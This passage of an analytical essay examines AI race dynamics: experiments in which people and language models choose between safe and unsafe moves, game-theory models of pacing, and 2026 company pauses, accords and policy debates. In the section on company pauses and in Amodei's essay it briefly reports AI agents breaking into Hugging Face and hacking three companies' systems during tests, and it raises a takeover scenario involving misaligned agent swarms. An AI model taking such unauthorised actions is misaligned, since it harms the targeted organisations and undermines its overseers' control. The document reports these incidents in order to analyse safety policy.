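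A person's willingness to gamble, which Fernández Domingos and Han measured beforehand with a choice between six bets, did not predict unsafe choices either. The rival's last choice predicted them better. In a level race, a player who had just chosen safe had 83 per cent higher odds of choosing unsafe if the rival had just chosen unsafe. This would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase in odds is wide, from about 26 to 167 per cent.

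The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each full step a player was behind raised its odds of choosing unsafe by 34 per cent, enough to turn an even chance into 57 per cent. A player falls one step behind when its rival has made two more unsafe choices than it has. The confidence interval runs from almost no effect to an increase of about 80 per cent (p = 0.048), and the result is no longer statistically significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.11). Players who had just chosen unsafe showed the opposite pattern, and were more likely to choose unsafe again if they were further ahead.

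Both effects come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han devised after their original predictions failed. The analysis they planned in advance allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking. In that analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice are 33 per cent higher after a rival's unsafe choice, rather than 83 per cent, and both this effect and that of being behind fall just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057 and 0.064). They also warn that each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the results don't show that one round's choice caused the next. It is therefore too strong to call falling behind a "driver" of unsafe development.

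### What the language models did

Pham and colleagues ran 30 races for each of seven models, with two copies of the same model playing each other. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 56 per cent for people. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

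The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. Pham and colleagues give these rates of unsafe choices for five of them, shown here with those of the people in the first experiment:

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
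| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly to risk, choosing unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. At these extremes it was close to the game-theoretic benchmark, a simulated population where successful strategies spread quickly and unsafe choices fall from 99 per cent at the lowest risk to 2 per cent at the highest. People's choices barely changed as the risk rose.

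GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as people's, but its choices followed a different pattern. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice from five facts about the race. The rival's last choice carried 48 per cent of the weight in these predictions for people, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, the model closest to people. Claude Opus 5's figure of 43 per cent is misleading, because both copies of the model based their choices on the maximum risk. Each copy's last choice therefore predicted the other's next one, even if neither was reacting to the other.

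The title's claim about diversity is based on sorting the first five rounds of every race into 11 common patterns. People produced all 11, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because it sets 340 different people against 60 records of one model following one prompt, which is more like asking the same person to play 60 times. Changing the prompt to tell a model that it was playing an executive with a high rather than a low appetite for risk raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

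Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five companies, using the two GPT models. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last, which is broadly consistent with a fear of falling behind. But when it played an executive with a high appetite for risk, the figures were 63 per cent in the lead and 50 per cent in last place. Unsafe choices move a company forward, so the companies in front are often the ones that were already taking more risks. Pham and colleagues suspect that this, rather than the model's reaction to its position, explains most of the reversal. The same problem affects the human data, in which winners chose unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

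It is also uncertain how well the models followed the race. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but reconstructed the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and calculated an expected payoff only 17 per cent. A model can't react to being behind if it can't work out that it is behind. Qwen wasn't one of the seven, so its results suggest that they may have had similar trouble but don't show how much.

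### Seeing the gap and seeing the restraint

These results give reasons both for and against transparency. People who saw their rival choose the safe option were more likely to choose it themselves, which favours letting rivals watch each other. But people may have taken more risk when they saw that they were behind, which favours secrecy. This differs from the reason for secrecy in Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race, where the danger came from learning that a rival was equally strong.

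Neither experiment can separate the effect of seeing a rival's choices from the effect of seeing the gap, because all players saw both, and an unsafe choice by the rival changes both at once. The estimates for human players suggest that the rival's choices matter more. Suppose two players are level and have both been choosing safe, and then one chooses unsafe and moves half a step ahead. If the other player had a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe, it rises to about 66 per cent, and nearly all of that increase comes from the rival's choice. But this calculation combines several imprecise estimates.

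The experiments provide even less evidence about trust. A player who copies an unsafe choice may have concluded that the rival will never hold back, or may just want the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han asked people what they had expected of their rival only after the race, in an open-ended survey question, so they had no measure of what players believed when they chose. Pham and colleagues gave some players a card that set out the immediate results of each choice, but it contained nothing new about the rival. The rate of unsafe choices was 61 per cent with the card and 52 per cent without it, with overlapping margins of error.

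A better test would show some pairs only each other's choices and others only the gap between them, and delay the information for a third group. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) reports a similar experiment using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some players saw their partner's past choices exactly, some saw a noisy signal that both players shared, and some saw a private noisy signal. People sustained cooperation in all three conditions and were more forgiving when the signals were noisy. This is encouraging for companies that have only imperfect information about each other, although nobody in that game could win a race by cheating once.

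*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) varied how much information simple computer programs had about their opponent's code. The programs cooperated more when they had more information. Code shows how a rival will respond to restraint, which is closer to what a developer needs to know before slowing down than how far ahead the rival is.

These races also differ from the theory in timing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models developers that can slow down and speed up again. In that model, a developer gains nothing by cheating because its rival responds immediately. In these races, a player can't respond until the next round, and can't respond at all after the last one. From the fifth round on, a player who breaks a tie with an unsafe choice has a 20 per cent chance of winning before the other can react.

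### A setback that spares the loser

The experiments differ most from the theory in who is harmed. In *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster ends both firms' profits, whichever caused it. In the experiments, a setback hits only the player who took the risk, and only if that player wins or ties. A reckless rival can therefore beat a player to the prize but can't put that player's own earnings at risk.

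A player in the experiments can also stay safe by coming second. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival chooses unsafe in all five rounds of a short race. A player who does the same earns 6 points on average, because the prize is so likely to vanish. Choosing safe once means losing by half a step but keeping 8.6 points for certain. An AI developer that drops back in Fudenberg and Koh's race gets no such protection. The experiments therefore can't show whether people would slow down to make a rival slow down too and so protect them both.

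Extending the setback to both players would not be enough to test this. In the five-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, B's single unsafe choice would reduce A's average only from 4.6 points to about 4.0, because a loser has little left to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers keep earning from what they have built after they stop, so each has a lot at stake in whether its rival stops too. An experiment would have to give the company in second place enough points for it to have the same stake.

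## What the AI companies said and did in 2026

Anthropic had publicly pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

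Under Anthropic's rule, a lead gives the company time to pause. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* suggests almost the opposite. In its model, evenly matched developers can offer to slow down without risk, while a leader finds that offer harder to make the larger its lead. Anthropic's rule makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to keep racing, since it can then pause only until they catch up.

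In June Anthropic called for a pause in frontier AI development that rivals would join and could verify. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company thought a pause by one developer would be easier to arrange but would mostly give the lead to any developer that kept going. Anthropic was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development. By May its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its systems.

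### A letter from the companies' own staff

In late July, more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause, and the statement did not commit any company to anything.

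The government could already hold up individual products. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar. But holding up one company's product doesn't slow its competitors, and the signatories wanted a way to slow all the companies.

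John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Common knowledge means that everybody knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It can decide the outcome of a coordination game, because two developers that both want to slow down will still race if neither knows what the other wants. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so each company learned something about senior people at the other. But most signatories don't set their company's pace, and people could sign just as sincerely if the race were a prisoner's dilemma.

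### Pauses after the companies' own accidents

The pauses of August and September followed accidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Anthropic's models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press reported the September pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). Most of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

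| Announced | Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and running its most capable models with tools | Until confident in additional safeguards |

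Each pause was temporary and covered only part of a company's work, and none depended on what a rival did. OpenAI restarted its largest run three days before Anthropic announced its own pause, and tied the end of the September pause to its own safeguards. Anthropic halted the kind of cybersecurity testing in which its own models had misbehaved. Those accidents are enough to explain its pause, although the announcement came 13 days after OpenAI's and might have been a response to it.

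Rivals also had few ways to check. Neither company yet had evaluators working inside it with employee-like access. OpenAI announced its August pauses after they had begun, and a rival that believed the announcement had ten days to respond before the largest run restarted.

The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether one company would slow down because another had, but better evidence about whether a developer can restart after stopping. OpenAI resumed a major training run within weeks, which fits *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* better than *Racing to Ruin*, where stops are permanent.

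Pachocki said, in a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expected more voluntary slowdowns and hoped they would become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established".

### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet in six to 12 months. He asked every leading company to act as if the attack had happened to it. A company that did so could slow down without first having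 an accident of its own.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so. He did not propose to halt training. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had, but he believed that by 2026 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that safety research advances at the same speed however capable the models are. If Amodei is right, that speed depends partly on having advanced models to study, so a pause can come too early to be useful.

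He set out three steps. Anthropic took the first on its own, by inviting in embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". In the third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz reports. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he told employees OpenAI was considering slowing development. Hassabis also expressed support. But ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied an industry-wide slowdown was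 unnecessary and pointed to Meta's delay of its own model.

Altman's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators is the clearest case in 2026 of one company following another. He made it within hours, and OpenAI did not need to trust Anthropic first, because letting evaluators in would harm it much less than falling behind. The promise was a step towards transparency, but Altman set no date or speed for a slowdown.

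Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Rivals would then take longer to see what a company had built, which makes a slowdown harder to sustain. Withholding a capability protects people from its misuse, but an unreleased system can still do harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

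Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the companies as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without "some assurance" that the other won't take advantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had used the same label in July. But a company that would slow down given that assurance is in a coordination game, not a prisoner's dilemma.

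The companies' financial stakes give some reason to fear the true dilemma. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the essay and that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, although Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares this with the pressure to catch up with Airbus that led Boeing to hide the limitations of the 737 Max. It contrasts Boeing with the scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to keep DNA research from getting ahead of knowledge of its risks, and who had much less to lose commercially by waiting.

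### An accord without a speed limit

President Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Officials met the signatories again on 3 December to set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as taking part. By the end of 2026, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for its internal controls and aims for an independent board committee to have reviewed its compliance.

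A company could meet all of these dates while developing at full speed. The accord's advantage is its breadth, since it includes companies such as Google and Meta that, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, had not announced embedded evaluators. If the signatories later agreed on a limit on how fast they develop AI, their auditors might be able to check compliance. For now, each company hires its own auditor, and a rival would have to decide how much to trust that auditor's reports.

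Google's public conduct changed little. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan website Freedom Bunker, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after Hassabis had backed a slower pace. These releases gave rivals no sign that Google had slowed down, though releases are an imperfect measure of development because a company may be publishing what it built months before.

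### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described a slowdown that did not follow an accident. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company wanted to improve the next model's security and alignment first, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress. It had moved dozens of engineers from capability research to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller experiments continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

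This comes closest to the costly signal in Kydd's theory of trust between states, a step that sets a developer back without ruining it. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. But he made the announcement 11 days after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing on the Nasdaq, so the news could not reduce what investors paid in that sale. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he also presented the company's measures as experiments, which leaves Anthropic free to drop them.

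Anthropic's delay did not depend on what its rivals did. Rivals would find it hard to confirm the delay for themselves, though METR's team inside Anthropic might be able to establish that pretraining had not begun. A few hours after the essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing shared limits on how much more intelligent than humans AI may become, with each company proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. The limits would bind OpenAI only if others agreed. In early December, Anthropic's delay had been public for only days, so its rivals had had little time to follow.

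Anthropic also began to limit its use of AI to build AI. It bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from work on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

A fixed wait slows development proportionally more as AI research gets faster. If each new model needs 120 days of work by the previous model, a 14-day wait makes the cycle 12 per cent longer and a 60-day wait makes it 50 per cent longer. If automation cuts the work to 30 days, the same waits lengthen the cycle by 47 and 200 per cent. These percentages are upper limits, because the older model could continue the research during the wait. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, however fast the work became.

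Amodei's last proposal for legislation is even closer to Fudenberg and Koh's idea of pacing. An agency would set capability thresholds and could stop a company from training or releasing a model that exceeds them until the company's safeguards had improved to match. Diario TI points out that he suggests no values for the thresholds. A company could therefore support the principle while expecting to stay below every threshold for years.

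Such rules would also depend on the quality of the evidence the agency received. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that a law could require a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily manipulate. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's AI law, SB 53, and another for its own decisions.

### Competition law

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support. The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat most agreements between competitors to limit output as automatically illegal. If two AI companies agreed not to build better AI for a year, they could therefore look like a cartel.

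Safety is a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society argued that it could forbid its members to make competing bids because competition on price would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the law doesn't let competitors justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

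This suspicion is reasonable. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, companies earn more when both advance, so only the danger gives them a reason to slow down together. If each company's progress hurt its rival more than it helped the company itself, both would profit from a joint slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. A regulator who saw only the slowdown couldn't tell whether the companies wanted to avoid the danger or increase their profits.

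A company can avoid the problem by acting alone in response to its rivals' public conduct, which the law generally allows. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategies need no agreement, since each developer reacts only to the other's capability. Published findings about that capability would therefore be legally safer than private assurances, which could be evidence of a secret agreement.

*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a more formal scheme. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause certain research, and the other developers would pause too once they learned of the failure. If the companies arranged this among themselves, a court might have to decide whether it was a restraint of trade, whereas if a law required it, they would only be complying. That is one reason for Amodei to ask for legislation. Another is that a voluntary scheme binds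 only the companies that join, and he wrote in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

### The charge that pacing protects incumbents

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. According to an Axios column reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he reasons that a large lab with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, but the makers of many small, specialised models can't. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, adds that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but doesn't address how to align the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

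Some defenders reply that the people calling for restraint mean what they say. O'Callahan, who signed the July letter, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows among the signatories is sincere. That may well be true, but a rule can protect incumbents even if its supporters don't intend it to.

A better reply is that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at the frontier, so most of the small developers Sacks has in mind would be exempt. A drawback is that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. The exemption also wouldn't help a start-up that hopes to reach the frontier, because it would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to challenge the leaders.

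Such rules may work partly by limiting the number of challengers. In most of the one-shot models, additional competitors make a race more dangerous, which is why Dziuda proposed limiting their number. Someone who accepts those models has to weigh the safety of a smaller field against higher prices and more power for a few companies, and the incumbents are poorly placed to make that judgment.

### Four levels of agreement with China

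American law would not bind Chinese developers. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the agreements with China that Amodei has considered, from the narrowest to the broadest. What each side would have to verify depends on what the other could gain by cheating.

| Agreement | Amodei's view | What a rival would need to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI help with biological weapons | A place to start | Little for public models, which anyone can test; much more for secret state research |
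| Tests of powerful models before release | Also a place to start | That the tests took place and that the developer acted on the results |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | More ambitious | How developers use AI inside their own laboratories |
| Full pause | Unlikely, because it is so hard to verify | That nobody is training advanced models anywhere, even in secret |

A government gains little by letting strangers use its country's chatbots to design a pathogen that could spread to its own people, so it has reason to keep the first agreement for public models even without inspection. But it could gain a great deal by secretly breaking a speed limit, so each side would need evidence of the other's internal progress, for example from evaluators embedded in the other's laboratories. A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that agreeing on a speed limit would be "very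 difficult" because of the military incentives.

By the end of November the two governments had taken one small step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Each government can use it to learn about an accident, but not to learn how fast the other side is developing AI. The first Chinese response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks the essay's language made matters worse, and suggests starting from what both sides stand to lose.

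Amodei opposes slowing American companies if Chinese ones remain free to advance. He wants the United States to restrict chip exports and prevent the copying of American models, so that its lead grows over three to five years and leaves both sides more room to negotiate. Gan's model of a pause supports part of this, because in it a follower with little computing power takes longer to catch up by cheating, which gives inspectors more time to detect the cheating.

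However, the same policy gives China less reason to sign. In Stafford and Trager's model, the trailing state agrees to stay behind because the leader keeps sharing knowledge with it. Amodei would instead give China fewer chips and make American models harder to copy. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They recommend that the United States be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both countries.

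### How long a lead can pay for

The fear of losing to China is a stronger argument against stopping than against slowing down. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones continued at full speed, a lead of that size would last six to 12 months. If American companies slowed to half speed instead, it would last 12 to 24 months. It would last longer if Chinese developers made much of their progress by copying American models, because the models they copied would be improving more slowly. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 per cent of such a lead.

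In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that this is enough. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

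This plan depends on being able to restart, as OpenAI did in August. It gives up some of the lead to find out whether China would respond to restraint, which nobody can learn while both sides are racing. If China doesn't respond, the country that paused first bears the loss.

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. The first reason would mostly no longer apply if China paused too, but the others would remain. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. If he would not, better verification could persuade him to accept a slower pace, but not a stop.

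A developer that is far behind can refuse to join a slowdown without defeating it. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends on the frontier, so a laggard adds nothing to it until it catches up. Refusals by companies already near the front matter most. Google, Meta and xAI can each build advanced models, and by early December no statement by their leaders had committed any of them to a particular pace.
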